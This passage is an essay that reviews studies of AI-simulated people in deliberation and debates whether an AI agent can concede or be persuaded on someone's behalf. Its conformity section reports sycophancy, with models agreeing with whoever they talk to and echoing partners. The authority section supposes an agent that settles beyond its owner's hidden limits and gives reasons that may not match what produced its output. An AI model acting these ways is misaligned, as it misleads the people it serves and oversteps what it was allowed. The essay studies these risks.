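All six models ended with a majority for halting construction, while the real panel favoured resuming it. The models missed the panel's final figure by 10 to 29 points. The panel's opening split was about two points off, so repeating it as the prediction would have been more accurate than any updating model.

When the researchers asked directly, all six models answered that the panel had recommended resuming, so a lack of information about the outcome can't be the reason. Having that information doesn't seem to have distorted the debates much either. When the plant was given a made-up name, no model came more than two points closer to the panel, and three moved further away.

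The agents did match the real panel in some respects. Where two groups of respondents differed clearly at the start, the models ordered them correctly in at least 17 of 21 comparisons, perhaps because the records included the party each person supported. When the researchers allowed "undecided" as an answer, the undecided share fell from the start of the debate to the end in every model, as it did in the real panel.

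Telling each agent the respondent's real opening answer also improved the forecasts. The final shares rose to between 43 and 54%, closer to the panel's in every model. But the forecasts improved mainly because the agents stopped updating. Many had given a different answer of their own after reading the summaries, and 88–100% of those ended on the side they had been told was theirs.

### Who made the argument

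Jang and colleagues also tested what moves an agent by changing only the supposed source of an argument. Each agent had taken a position after reading the summaries. It then saw a statement against that position, labelled in one of four ways, and answered again. The table shows how many agents went over to the statement's side:

| Supposed source | GPT-6-sol | Range across six models |
|---|---|---|
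| The agent's own last turn | 92.6% | 81–93% |
| No source given | 74.5% | 36–91% |
| An expert on the issue | 33.5% | 15–76% |
| Another participant in the group | 18.1% | 10–57% |

In a real deliberation, people hear nearly all their arguments from experts and other participants. GPT-6-sol shifted least when arguments were labelled as coming from these sources. The order of the labels by effect was the same in five of the six models, and the sixth, Claude-Haiku-5.5, swapped only the last two.

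The high figure for the agent's own turn probably reflects inference rather than persuasion. A language model playing a character has to work out what that character thinks, and what the character has just said is excellent evidence. If the agent has just argued for a halt, the model will naturally continue the text as if the agent wants one. Jang and colleagues leave the mechanism open and list several other possibilities, including that the agent persuades itself by repeating reasons. Experiments on choice blindness showed that people sometimes do something similar, and people may well trust experts more than strangers too. But the researchers didn't show the labelled statements to people, so the test can't measure how far the agents' ordering differs from a human one.

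The Shin-Kori comparison has other limits. Each agent had only five facts about its respondent: age, sex, province, occupation and party. Park and colleagues used two-hour interviews, and a richer record like that might produce better starting views and better updating. The agents' discussion stage consisted of two short summaries and three rounds of talk, whereas the real participants had three days with experts, questions and moderators. The researchers had no individual records from the later stages, so they could compare only totals, which may make the agents look better or worse at predicting individuals than they were.

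### Following the crowd

Other experiments compare each simulated person with the individual it copies. Proma and colleagues used records of 341 people who had rated political statements about immigration or oil and fuel from 0 to 4. These people then saw others' ratings and reasons and could revise their own. Each person did this three times, which gave 1,023 cases. Twelve language models received each person's demographics and personality scores and went through the same steps with the same material.

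Proma and colleagues measured conformity as the correlation between two quantities, the gap between the average rating a person saw and their own first rating, and the change in that person's rating afterward. Someone who rates a statement 1, sees an average of 3 and changes their rating to 2 has a gap of +2 and a change of +1. A correlation of zero would mean that people's changes were unrelated to what they saw. The correlation was about 0.32 for the real people. It was higher for 11 of the 12 models, in most cases between 0.38 and 0.55, and eight of those differences were statistically significant. The remaining model hardly responded to others' ratings. A model's changes also correlated only weakly with those of the person it was playing, so even a model that changed its ratings by the right amount on average mostly changed them for the wrong individuals.

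These were open models given profiles that contained little detail, and the larger ones did not always do better. The prompt also included an instruction to give a reason "explaining your update", which may have made the models more likely to update.

Peng and colleagues also found more conformity in simulated people than in real ones. In one of their experiments, 300 people and their digital twins rated how likely they would be to share various news articles. The number of likes on an article shifted the people's ratings by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale and the twins' by 0.99. In another experiment, mentioning in job adverts that the firm used a hiring algorithm lowered people's expectations of social contact there by 0.59 points, but their twins' by only about 0.09. The twins responded too much to some information and too little to other information, so one overall correction wouldn't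 fix both.

*DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) probably has the best data so far on how individuals change in conversation. The researchers put 2,788 Americans into 697 groups of four to discuss one of 107 controversial statements, such as "Euthanasia can be justified." Participants privately rated their agreement from 1 to 6 and explained their rating. They then met each of the other three in turn, with a short public post and a four-minute chat each time, and privately rated their agreement again at the end. The researchers also built twins of the participants with seven language models and had them hold the same discussions. They gave each twin its person's real opening view and the reasons for it, which most of the agents in the Korean study lacked.

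In Chuang and colleagues' study, the simulated groups converged much more strongly than the human ones. The researchers also fine-tuned three smaller models on what participants had written. Those models converged less, including on topics outside their training data, but their changes of opinion still differed from people's.

Such convergence could mean that each twin gives way too easily to the others. There is good reason to suspect this, because models trained to be helpful tend to agree with whoever they are talking to. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) documents this tendency with human users, and *Echoing* (Shekkizhar et al., 2025) describes agents that lose their assigned identity and echo their partner. An over-agreeable model of the nurse would negotiate poorly against a pushy neighbour.

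But the sealed monologues suggest another explanation, which is that agents drifting towards the same default will end up agreeing even if none of them responds to the others. A control like the monologue is useful because the two explanations predict different results when an agent is alone. Both may be true of the same model, depending on whether it has a strong default on the question. In Proma and colleagues' experiment, the conformity measure tracks what each agent saw, so a shared default is less likely to account for all of the measured conformity.

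### Which arguments change minds

A model could change its position about as often as people do, but in response to different arguments. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested this with posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users explain an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users mark the replies that change their view. Chen and colleagues paired each of 3,016 successful replies with an unsuccessful one to the same post. They told eight language models to play the person who wrote the post and say whether each reply had changed that person's view.

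The models were wrong 41–46% of the time, when tossing a coin would be wrong 50% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, puts this on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Half the replies had succeeded, so chance agreement is 0.5. The best model, GPT-5.5, was right 58.9% of the time, for a chance-corrected score of (0.589 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.178. The worst, GPT-4o-mini, scored 0.079.

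GLM-4.7 missed most of the successful replies, while Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite accepted most of the unsuccessful ones. The choice of model may therefore affect how stubborn the simulated nurse is at least as much as anything in her records does. Overall, though, the models agreed with one another considerably more than with the people they were playing.

The models differed most from people in how they responded to new material. Replies that used different words from the original post were more likely to persuade people and less likely to persuade the models. If models respond best to replies that stay close to what the person has already said, they will be least accurate when an exchange brings up something new, like the night shifts, and the predictive claim depends on those cases. The models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility.

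The test was hard because a model had only one post to go on, and a human stranger might not have done much better. Some replies may also have gone unmarked because the poster never read them properly. And unlike most parties to a dispute, people who post on this forum have asked for someone to change their mind.

### Making the change adjustable

One response to these failures is to stop leaving the change of view to the language model. Yang, Flechtner and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Engine*, describe a system that calculates an agent's stance with a formula and uses the language model mainly to read and write. A model picks out the arguments in each incoming message and marks each as for or against the proposal under discussion. The system then scores each argument's strength from 0 to 1 and sets aside the weaker of any two that say nearly the same thing. The rest go into this sum:

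L = Σ p × ln(1 + s × γ)

Here p is +1 for an argument in favour and −1 for one against, and s is its strength. For the arguments the agent started with, γ is a setting called anchoring. For those it hears later, γ is a setting called uptake. The system converts L into a stance between −1 (fully against) and +1 (fully in favour):

S = 2 ÷ (1 + e^(−L)) − 1

The language model then writes a reply to match that stance.

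Suppose the proposal is to ban leaf blowers before noon, and the agent simulating a man who owns one starts with a single argument against the ban, of strength 0.8. With anchoring at 0.5, L is −ln(1.4), or about −0.34, and his stance is −0.17. His neighbour's agent then mentions that she works night shifts, an argument for the ban with strength 0.9. If uptake is 1, this adds ln(1.9), about 0.64, to L, and his stance becomes +0.15. If uptake is 0.2, it adds only ln(1.18), about 0.17, and he stays slightly opposed at −0.09.

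The settings work as intended. In one series of debates on compulsory voting, an agent based on GPT-4o-mini started at +0.93 and faced 15 rounds of counter-arguments. It ended at +0.81 with uptake at 0.2 and at −0.49 with uptake at 1. A researcher can also look up which arguments produced a change, which isn't possible with an ordinary prompted agent. But this shows only that the agent follows the formula. Yang and colleagues say the formula describes how their system updates, not how a person would.

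To test the formula against real people, they took 2,495 participants from the *DEBATE* discussions, started the formula from each person's real opening view, fed in the messages that person had received, and compared the result with the person's final private rating. A forecast that nobody changes their mind had a typical error of 0.489 on the scale from −1 to +1. The formula, with the best single pair of settings for everyone, had an error of 0.466, about 5% lower. Some of that small gain may have nothing to do with arguments, because anchoring in this version multiplies the person's opening position. Any value below 1 therefore pulls the predicted opinion towards the middle, even if the person receives no messages.

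The formula was far more accurate for some people than for others. Of the 2,495 people, 1,379 did not move, 542 moved in the direction the arguments pointed, and 400 moved against it. For those who moved with the arguments, a high uptake setting cut the error from 0.718 to 0.395. However, Yang and colleagues sorted people into these groups by their final ratings, and they point out that nobody could assign the settings this way beforehand. Only 58% of the 942 movers went in the direction the arguments pointed, so even a perfect record of the arguments someone heard helps little in predicting the direction of change unless one also knows how that person responds to them.

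Calibrating the system for a real individual would take more than one discussion. Suppose a woman goes from "probably agree" to "lean agree" after hearing one opposing argument of strength 0.8. Yang and colleagues assign these answers L values of 1.5 and 0.5, so:

0.5 = (anchoring × 1.5) − ln(1 + 0.8 × uptake)

Anchoring of 0.6 with uptake of 0.61 fits this, and so does anchoring of 0.5 with uptake of 0.36. The two versions of her would react differently to the next argument, but a developer can't tell them apart from one before-and-after pair. That would require following her through several discussions on different subjects, with a private rating after each exchange and a full record of what she heard. The developer could fit her settings on some of the discussions and check them on the others. The check might fail, because someone who is open-minded about zoning may be immovable about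 abortion, and then no single uptake value would describe her.

Even a well-calibrated version would track only one number on one proposal. The nurse might decide that she now mainly wants her neighbour to answer her notes, without changing her position on the noon ban.

### What these failures rule out

Together, these experiments give strong reason not to trust current systems to predict what view a particular person will hold after an argument. The failures appear in Korean and American material, with many models, and at every stage from the opening view to the response to a single reply. They also differ from model to model, which makes them hard to correct for. A developer who wants to model how a person's views change would, for now, often do better to keep the person's last known view unchanged.

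These results don't rule out a system that changes its mind as people do. Most of the agents had thin profiles, and nobody had trained them to do this. When Chuang and colleagues trained models on real discussions, one of the main faults shrank. Nothing in the results suggests a barrier that more data of that kind could not lower.

There may still be a limit to how accurately a simulation can predict whether someone will change their mind. If the nurse might or might not have given way on the same morning, with the same information, depending on how a remark struck her, no one could reliably predict whether she would.

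### A test with forecasts made in advance

A fair test would need real people, a real decision and individual forecasts that the modellers could not adjust afterwards. Researchers could recruit 300 people who are about to attend a deliberative poll, or who have agreed to mediation with a neighbour, and interview each of them at length. Before the event, the modellers would give an outsider a forecast of each person's final view, made without seeing the discussion. They would also hand over the frozen updating model, which the outsider would later run on what the other participants had said.

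The outsider should withhold the person's own words from that second run, because a message such as "all right, you've convinced me" would reveal the person's final view. Other people's replies would still reveal some of what the person said, so the forecast made before the event would remain the stricter test. The *DEBATE* records already contain opening views, messages and final views, but they are public, and future models may have trained on them.

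The updating model would have to beat a forecast that nobody changes. Take a yes/no question and suppose for simplicity that everyone's opening view is known. With s again as the share of people who switch, let h be the share of those switchers the model catches and f the share of the others it wrongly expects to switch. The model wins only if:

s × h > (1 − s) × f

If 30% of people switch, a simulation must identify switchers at more than 2.3 times the rate at which it wrongly flags non-switchers for most of its predicted switches to be correct. If 10% switch, the ratio must exceed nine. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, GLM-4.7 recognised 38% of the successful replies and wrongly accepted 27% of the unsuccessful ones, a ratio of 1.4. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite's ratio was 1.1. Those judgments concerned single replies, not whole discussions, but they suggest that present models fall well short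 of the ratios needed.

Two controls would show where any success came from. The outsider could run the frozen model again with a transcript from a different group that discussed the same question. If the model did just as well, it would not be using what was said to this person, which is the fault the sealed monologues exposed. Some recruits, chosen at random, could also receive the briefing material and answer the questions without meeting anyone, to show how much people change on their own.

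The researchers should ask for final views in people's own words as well as on a scale, so that participants can offer new proposals, and ask again a month later to see whether any change lasted. They could also ask a spouse or close friend of each participant to make the same forecast. If 30% of the 300 switched, the roughly 90 switchers would be enough to distinguish a model that identifies half of them from one that identifies a third. A model that passed on local planning disputes would refute step 4 for updating models on questions of that kind, though it might still fail on family quarrels.

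## Whether anyone else can concede or be persuaded on a person's behalf

Suppose a model passed this test perfectly. It would correctly forecast the nurse's answer to anything the man with the leaf blower told her, so the predictive claim would be false for her. Step 5 of the argument, the claim about standing, is that something would still be missing if the neighbours replaced the conversation with the forecast. What is missing depends on whether the nurse was supposed to change her stance, be persuaded or concede, since a person can do any one of these without the others.

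### Stances, reasons and commitments

A stance change is a difference between the positions someone states before and after an exchange, whatever caused it. Suppose the man says at breakfast that seven is a reasonable hour to start and says by evening that nine would be better. If he says so only because he has hurt his back and wants to lie in, his stance has changed but he has not been persuaded. Persuasion is a change caused by a reason the person accepts, such as that someone who works all night needs the morning to sleep. He might accept that reason and be too proud to admit it. In a concession, a party gives up a claim and becomes answerable for doing so. The man could concede without being persuaded, by agreeing to start at noon just to stop the angry notes.

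In *Fallacies* (1970), the Australian philosopher Charles Hamblin proposed a way to keep track of such acts. In his model, each speaker in a dialogue has a commitment store, a running list of the statements that speaker has made or accepted. In one of his systems, an assertion also goes on the listener's list unless the listener objects. Hamblin stressed that a speaker need not believe a statement to be committed to it.

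At the start of the neighbours' conversation, the man's list of commitments contains "Seven is a reasonable time to start." The nurse tells him that she works nights and sleeps until noon, and he doesn't dispute it, so that goes on his list too. She asks whether people should be able to sleep without machinery under their window, and he says yes. His commitments are now hard to reconcile, and she can ask him which one he wants to drop. If he answers "All right, not before noon," he has dropped the first. He can still start at seven the next Saturday, but then she can quote him and he owes her an explanation. A survey of his opinions would not record what he had conceded to her or that he owed her an explanation for going back on it.

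Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe developed the idea in *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995). They use "concession" more narrowly, for a statement that a speaker lets the other side use as a premise without having to defend it. Their distinction between persuasion and negotiation is more useful here. A persuasion dialogue starts from a conflict of opinion and aims to resolve it by argument, while a negotiation starts from a conflict of interests and aims at a deal. A negotiation over the leaf blower can succeed even if neither neighbour changes their mind. But if they are arguing about whether seven is a reasonable hour and one of them gives way out of tiredness, the persuasion dialogue has failed, because argument didn't resolve their disagreement.

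### What people mean by "not authentic"

The complaint that a simulated change of mind isn't authentic can mean several things, and each has a different remedy:

- **Attitude.** The nurse's own view hasn't changed. Her model accepts noon, but she still wants quiet until two.
- **Encounter.** Even if her view has changed, the change didn't come from dealing with her neighbour.
- **Commitment.** She hasn't bound herself to anything, so he has no right to rely on it.

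Suppose the nurse reads the two models' exchange and comes round to noon. Her attitude has changed, but she hasn't met her neighbour, and she isn't committed to anything until she tells him. If she had signed a document letting the model settle on her behalf, the deal would bind her even if she never read it, and her attitude might not change.

The complaints also matter to different people. Her neighbour mostly needs the commitment, because he wants to plan his Saturdays. Her attitude matters to him if she is likely to keep leaving notes regardless of the deal. The encounter may matter most to the nurse. When her neighbour tells her face to face that he had no idea she worked nights and is sorry, he acknowledges her in a way that a time limit agreed between two programs does not. Lazar and Manuali see this value in the encounter.

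### Deciding and predicting

A well-known argument in the philosophy of action seems to show that no forecast could replace a decision. Stuart Hampshire and H. L. A. Hart gave an early version in *Decision, Intention and Certainty* (1958). They argued that people have a kind of certainty about their own future actions that comes from deciding on them. A woman who has decided to take the early train knows that she will take it without working this out from records of her past journeys. If she were certain from those records alone, Hampshire and Hart thought, she would be treating the journey as outside her control and would have nothing left to decide.

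Moran (2004), in *Precis of Authority and Estrangement*, extends the contrast from actions to beliefs and feelings. People answer what Moran calls a theoretical question about their own minds, such as "What is it that I feel about him?", by discovering something already there, and they answer a deliberative question by making up their minds. Someone who wonders whether she believes it will rain normally looks at the sky rather than examining herself for signs of the belief. A patient may accept on her therapist's word that she resents her brother and still see nothing in his conduct to resent. In Moran's terms, she can attribute the resentment to herself but can't avow it. The nurse would be in a similar position if she learned from a flawless model that she had forgiven her neighbour.

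This also explains why greater accuracy wouldn't give the model the right to speak for the nurse. The philosopher McGeer argues that we usually let people have the last word on what they think because they can shape their own states of mind and so are responsible for them, not because they have the best information. If McGeer is right, a model could know the nurse better than she knows herself and still lack that authority.

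But Hampshire and Hart were writing about a person's certainty about her own actions. They worry that the nurse can't coolly predict her answer while she is still making up her mind. This doesn't stop another person, or a model, from predicting it. A husband who is sure what his wife will order doesn't prevent her from choosing.

The worry may be mistaken even about one's own case. *Prediction and Decision* (Hieronymi 2026) describes a woman considering whether to adopt a child. Her best friend is confident that she will, and she trusts her friend enough to say "Yes, I know I will." But she hasn't decided, because she doesn't yet see the reasons the way her friend expects her to. When she does, her trust in the prediction is no obstacle and, if anything, grows. Hieronymi concludes that people can be certain of a future decision and still have to make it. Certainty makes deciding pointless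 only when the outcome doesn't depend on the decision, as with everyone's eventual death.

The part of the argument that survives is a distinction between two questions. Anyone can ask whether a tennis player will lose a match, and answer by looking at evidence such as the opponent's strength. Only the player can ask whether *to* lose it, and he answers by considering reasons for throwing the match. Hieronymi points out that no amount of evidence on the first question settles the second. This does apply to third-party forecasts. Someone with a perfect model of the nurse can establish that she will accept noon, but she still has to decide whether to accept it.

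The nurse may use the forecast when she decides. A player who is sure to lose might throw the match to save his strength, and she might likewise agree to noon on Tuesday, because an evening of argument on Friday would end there anyway. She has then decided for a sensible reason. She would be deceiving herself only if she pretended that the forecast had settled the matter without her, which Hieronymi, following Sartre, counts as bad faith.

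However, the argument shows more about forecasts than about agents. A lawyer who receives an offer does more than predict what her client would say. She faces the practical question of whether to accept it for the client, and she answers it by deciding. An AI agent with the power to accept offers at least does the same job, whether or not it really decides anything. So although a forecast is never a decision, someone else may still be able to decide for the nurse.

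A concession is easier to delegate than a private decision because it requires an act that the other party can rely on, and people have long authorised others to perform such acts for them. Soteriou, in *Determining the Future*, compares a decision with a belief about when the tide will come in. A swimmer can't drop that belief unless her evidence changes, but she can drop her plan to swim whenever she likes, because she imposed it on herself. If the nurse decides to accept noon and tells nobody, she has conceded nothing. Once she tells her neighbour that she accepts, she can't change her mind so freely, because unless he releases her she would be breaking her word and would have to answer for it.

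### Four cases

Suppose the nurse wants no noise before two. Her neighbour can't wait that long, because he looks after his father on Saturday afternoons, but she doesn't know about the father.

On Monday a forecaster writes "She will accept noon" and seals it in an envelope. On Friday the neighbours talk, the nurse hears about the father, and she accepts noon. The conversation changed her attitude and she committed herself, and the forecast contributed to neither. If the neighbour had opened the envelope on Tuesday and told her that the matter was closed, she could have objected, and the forecast's accuracy would have been no defence.

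**An envoy with a mandate.** The nurse sends her sister with instructions to accept noon or anything later. The sister agrees to noon, and this binds the nurse because the nurse said beforehand that it would. If the story about the father moves anyone, it moves the sister. If the neighbour makes an offer that the instructions don't cover, such as paying to soundproof the bedroom window in return for starting at nine, the sister has to ask the nurse.

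Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a signature by someone without authority has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it. But if an envoy exceeds a private limit set by the state, the state can't escape the treaty on that ground unless it had told the other side about the limit. The same problem arises if the nurse's AI agent agrees to ten despite hidden instructions to accept nothing before eleven. A neighbour who never saw those instructions has a fair case for holding the nurse to ten.

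The American Bar Association's model rules leave the decision to settle with the client, but a lawyer can still bind a client who was neither persuaded nor willing to settle. In *Waugh v H. B. Clifford & Sons* (1982), the English Court of Appeal held a building firm to terms that its solicitors had accepted against its instructions, because the other side was entitled to assume that solicitors conducting a case could settle it. Many settlements also state that neither side admits being in the wrong, so a client can give up a claim without accepting the opponent's argument.

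**A complete emulation.** Imagine software that reproduces the nurse's brain in every relevant detail. Engineers make the copy on Thursday, and on Friday it talks to the neighbour while the nurse sleeps. It remembers writing the notes, and it is angry at first but relents when it hears about the father. If it thinks at all, it has been persuaded. The copy is deciding whether to accept, not predicting what the nurse would do, so the difference between predicting and deciding gives no grounds for an objection here.

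But the nurse wakes up on Saturday as angry as before. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that psychological continuity with a later person matters much more in survival than being strictly the same person. On his view, the copy might be as good a continuation of Thursday's nurse as the woman in the bed. But the woman in the bed still took no part in Friday's conversation, because she and the copy each continue Thursday's nurse, not each other. If the engineers could transfer the copy's memories to her, she might well come to share its new view. Whether the copy's promise binds her depends on whether she agreed to that on Thursday.

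| | Her attitude changes | She deals with her neighbour | The result binds her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed prediction alone | No | No | No |
| Sealed prediction, then a conversation | Yes | Yes | Yes, through her own words |
| Envoy | Not necessarily | No | Yes, within the mandate |
| Lawyer | Not necessarily | No | Usually |
| Emulation | No, only the copy's does | No, only the copy does | Only if she authorised it |

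Another person can therefore concede for the nurse but can't be persuaded for her. If the sister comes home and repeats what she heard about the father, and the nurse finds it convincing, then the nurse herself has been persuaded.

### Representatives who give way for others

The strongest objection to step 5 is that people concede on behalf of others all the time. Members of parliament trade away parts of a budget that their voters wanted. The nurse probably works under a pay deal in which a union negotiator gave up some of what she had asked for. If people could concede only for themselves, these agreements would bind hardly anyone.

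The objection succeeds against a broad reading of step 5. As Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651), someone who makes an agreement with another man's authority binds that man "no less than if he had made it himself". But step 5 as written is about correct prediction, and predicting someone correctly doesn't give anyone authority to act for them. The pay deal binds the nurse because of the negotiator's role.

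Hanna Pitkin separated likeness from authority in *The Concept of Representation* (1967). Members of a parliament may resemble the population in age, sex and income, but they can be held to account only for what they do. Developers of simulated people mostly advertise likeness, but even a perfect likeness of the nurse has no more right to settle her dispute than an identical twin would. A lawyer may have that right without being anything like her.

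Voters had authorised Edmund Burke to represent them, and they could hold him to account and remove him, but a likeness lacks that authority and accountability. After Bristol elected him to parliament in 1774, Burke told the voters that he wouldn't take instructions from them. He asked, "what sort of reason is that, in which the determination precedes the discussion"? The same objection would have applied to a static model of each voter, because its views would have been fixed before the discussion began. Burke went on to support freer trade with Ireland, which many Bristol merchants opposed, and in 1780 he withdrew from the contest there when he saw that he would lose. Cosmos Institute notes that Burke and James Madison both expected representatives to improve on the public's views, a standard that a delegate would fail to meet if it exactly reproduced a voter's present opinion.

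An elected representative's authority doesn't depend on each voter's consent, however. People who voted against Burke had to obey the laws he helped pass, because everyone was subject to the same procedure. No such procedure authorizes a personal AI delegate, so its authority to commit the nurse has to come from her, unless a law provides another basis.

Even a good representative can't be persuaded on behalf of the people she represents. A politician who comes to support a tax after months of hearings still has to argue for it to her voters, who weren't at the hearings. Union members sometimes vote down deals that their negotiators recommend, probably in part because only the negotiators heard the employer's case in detail.

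### Whether an AI agent could have the same authority

Authorisation looks like the easiest condition for an AI agent to meet. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which nearly every American state has adopted, allows two parties' electronic agents to form a contract even if no human was aware of what the agents did. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. If the nurse knowingly gives an agent the power to settle the noise dispute, and it accepts noon, there is no good reason to deny that she has conceded.

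A person's authorisation has to cover the specific act done on her behalf. Someone who spends two hours telling an AI interviewer about her life has agreed to be studied, but she hasn't authorised a model built from the transcript to settle anything for her. Nor can a campaign's simulation of a voter settle anything for him if he doesn't know it exists. Signing up to a system like the one in *Habermolt* comes closer to authorising an agent, but a person can agree to let an agent express her opinions in a discussion without agreeing to be bound by any concessions it makes.

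Constructed preferences make authorisation harder because the nurse can write clear instructions only if she has already worked out what she wants. On questions where people form their views as they discuss them, she will have to give the agent either wide discretion or instructions that she might reject after ten minutes of talking. A lawyer in that position would phone the client. An agent that reaches a settlement in a fraction of a second can't consult her, and slowing it down enough to do so would remove much of its appeal.

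Accountability raises other difficulties. A solicitor who ignores instructions may have to pay damages and can lose the right to practise. A language model has no money and no licence, so any penalty has to fall on its supplier or its owner. The law could solve this by making suppliers liable and requiring them to carry insurance, as it does in other trades. A reliable explanation is harder to get. The nurse can ask her agent why it conceded, but the reasons it gives may not be what led to the output. In the Korean experiments by Jang and colleagues, a single line in the prompt determined whether agents kept their positions, and an owner who asked her agent for its reasons might never learn of such a line.

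Lawyers also normally can't act for both sides of a dispute. Two neighbours could easily have agents that run on the same model, and Jang and colleagues found that agents tend to drift towards their model's default answer. If such agents handled most of a city's noise disputes, one company's default could become the usual settlement without anyone having argued for it.

Anyone who knows what the agent has done can easily dismiss it. Bristol had to wait six years to be rid of Burke, whereas the nurse can switch off her agent in a second. But switching it off in the morning doesn't undo forty agreements it made overnight. Politicians also behave differently because they want to keep their seats. The threat of being switched off has no obvious equivalent effect on a model, though it may have some effect on a supplier that wants to keep its customers. P2P Foundation's *AI and the Cost of Democratic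 Coordination* proposes making a political agent a "delegate on a leash", with logs that people can inspect, clear human confirmation and easy appeal. Limits on what the agent may give away and a cooling-off period would also help. If the nurse has to confirm every term before it takes effect, the agent only drafts the deal and she makes the concession herself.

These are reasons to be careful about what people authorise AI agents to do, but none of them shows that an AI agent could never concede on a person's behalf.

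### What taking part does to people

Someone could accept all of this and still think that deliberating through a properly authorised agent defeats the purpose. People often compare it to sending a robot to the gym, since the owner doesn't get any stronger however much the robot lifts.

Cosmos Institute traces this idea to Aristotle, who thought that people become just by doing just acts, and to Athens, where the assembly met about forty times a year and a council drawn by lot set its agenda, although a few professional administrators could have decided faster. John Stuart Mill expected occasional public duties to bring a milder version of the same benefit, because they make a private person weigh interests other than his own. Cosmos Institute also rejects the compromise of designing AI to train citizens because, on its view, people develop in this way only by sharing responsibility for real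 consequences with others whose lives are bound up with theirs. It does accept tools that make taking part easier, such as one that puts a council's planning documents into plain language.

In *The Jury and Democracy* (2010), John Gastil and his colleagues matched American court records with voting records and found that people who had seldom voted became more likely to vote after deliberating on a criminal jury. This gives Tocqueville some support, though voting more often is very different from judging more wisely.

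In some cases the exchange also makes the settlement possible. ISAIAH is a coalition in Minnesota whose members include churches, Islamic centres, childcare providers and Black barbershops. When the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, progressive Christians in the coalition were furious, while many of its Muslim and rural members and the barbershops supported the ruling. According to Doran Schrantz, its director at the time, the coalition held together because its leaders had spent years meeting regularly and working through their differences. The next year it helped win a large package of social legislation, when its allies controlled the state senate by one vote. Schrantz had an interest in crediting her own methods, and nobody can know what would have happened without the meetings. Still, even if perfect models of the members had found the same compromise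 in seconds, members who had never dealt with one another probably would not have trusted each other to keep it.

The reply is that many disputes only need to be settled and don't have to make anyone a better citizen. When two drivers scrape bumpers in a car park, their insurers agree on who pays, and nobody minds that the drivers didn't grow by working it out themselves. The gym comparison works only where exercise is the aim, and people who need to move a piano are glad of a machine. It would be hard to justify telling the nurse, after a twelve-hour shift, that she must argue with her neighbour for the good of her character when an agent could do it and let her sleep.

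Taking part is also much harder for some people than for others. By Cosmos Institute's own figures, about 30,000 of the 250,000 to 300,000 people under Athenian rule were full citizens. The others included women and slaves, whose work helped give citizens time for the assembly. A modern council that meets on weekday evenings also excludes people who work nights, though less brutally. An agent would at least give the nurse some say in that council.

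The formative argument is stronger where the parties must keep living together. A rule about leaf blowers won't settle a dispute over next summer's barbecue, and neighbours who have talked once will probably find it easier to talk again. The argument is also stronger for a whole town than for any one resident. Each resident might have a good reason to send an agent to each meeting, but if everyone did so for twenty years, few people would have any practice at settling things with those who disagree. A town could prevent this by reserving some decisions for residents who attend in person and using agents for the rest.

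## The reply that a model could predict the person's idealized view

The tests of simulated people compare a model's output with what the person said after an exchange. A defender of these systems can reject that standard. If the nurse argues with her neighbour at the end of a twelve-hour shift, the view she finishes with depends partly on how tired she is, who speaks first and whether he is rude. The defender would rather predict her idealized view, which is what she would think under better conditions, such as full information and careful reflection. So the defender can accept step 4 but deny that the view an exchange happens to produce is the one worth predicting.

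There are good reasons to take this reply seriously. The students who chose between imaginary jobs dropped many of their new attitudes within fifteen minutes, and groups of like-minded people tend to become more extreme when they talk to each other. People also often disown things they said late at night. The nurse has only one evening, while a model can take in every relevant document and run the same conversation a thousand times with different openings, without getting tired.

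Some arithmetic shows how far the reply could go. Take a yes/no question, and suppose that an evening of argument leaves the nurse with her idealized view 70% of the time, while a model predicts that view correctly 80% of the time. If their errors are independent:

- Model right, evening wrong: 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24
- Evening right, model wrong: 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14

The model and the nurse disagree in 38% of cases, and the model is right in 63% of those (0.24 ÷ 0.38). On these figures, anyone who cared only about the nurse's idealized view should believe the model over her. But the figures are invented, and nobody could measure the real ones without first finding out what her idealized view is.

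### What the idealized view might be

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, imagines giving an ordinary person, A, unlimited powers of thought and complete, vivid knowledge of their own character and circumstances. He calls the result A+ and identifies A's good with whatever A+ would want A to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and homesick and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make his stomach worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. Philosophers call this a full-information account of a person's good.

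Richard Brandt's version, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), relies on a treatment he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person calls the relevant facts to mind vividly and repeatedly, and the desires that survive are the rational ones. *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman 1988) retells Brandt's example of a Harvard professor with a job offer from Los Angeles, who should ask himself whether he would prefer the new job after this treatment.

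Brandt counts only the information available in the person's own time. Loeb (1995) objects in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* that this makes someone's good depend too much on the science of the day. A smoker who lived before doctors had linked cigarettes to cancer could pass Brandt's test and still be harming himself. Brandt's limit suits a model, however, since a developer can't supply facts that nobody has discovered.

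In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the goal of a future AI powerful enough to reshape the world should start from what humankind would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky describes Fred's volition as a wish for box B, because Fred would ask for that box if he knew where the diamond was.

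Other parts of the formula change more than Fred's factual beliefs. Suppose Fred has decided to kill Steve. He says Steve is a danger to others, but he actually hates Steve and wishes he hated nobody. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition. He also names three ways an extrapolated wish can be unreliable. Spread means that the wish is unpredictable, muddle means that it contradicts itself, and distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are now. The distance to box B is short because Fred would accept it at once. If the distance were long, he would find his own extrapolated wish incomprehensible.

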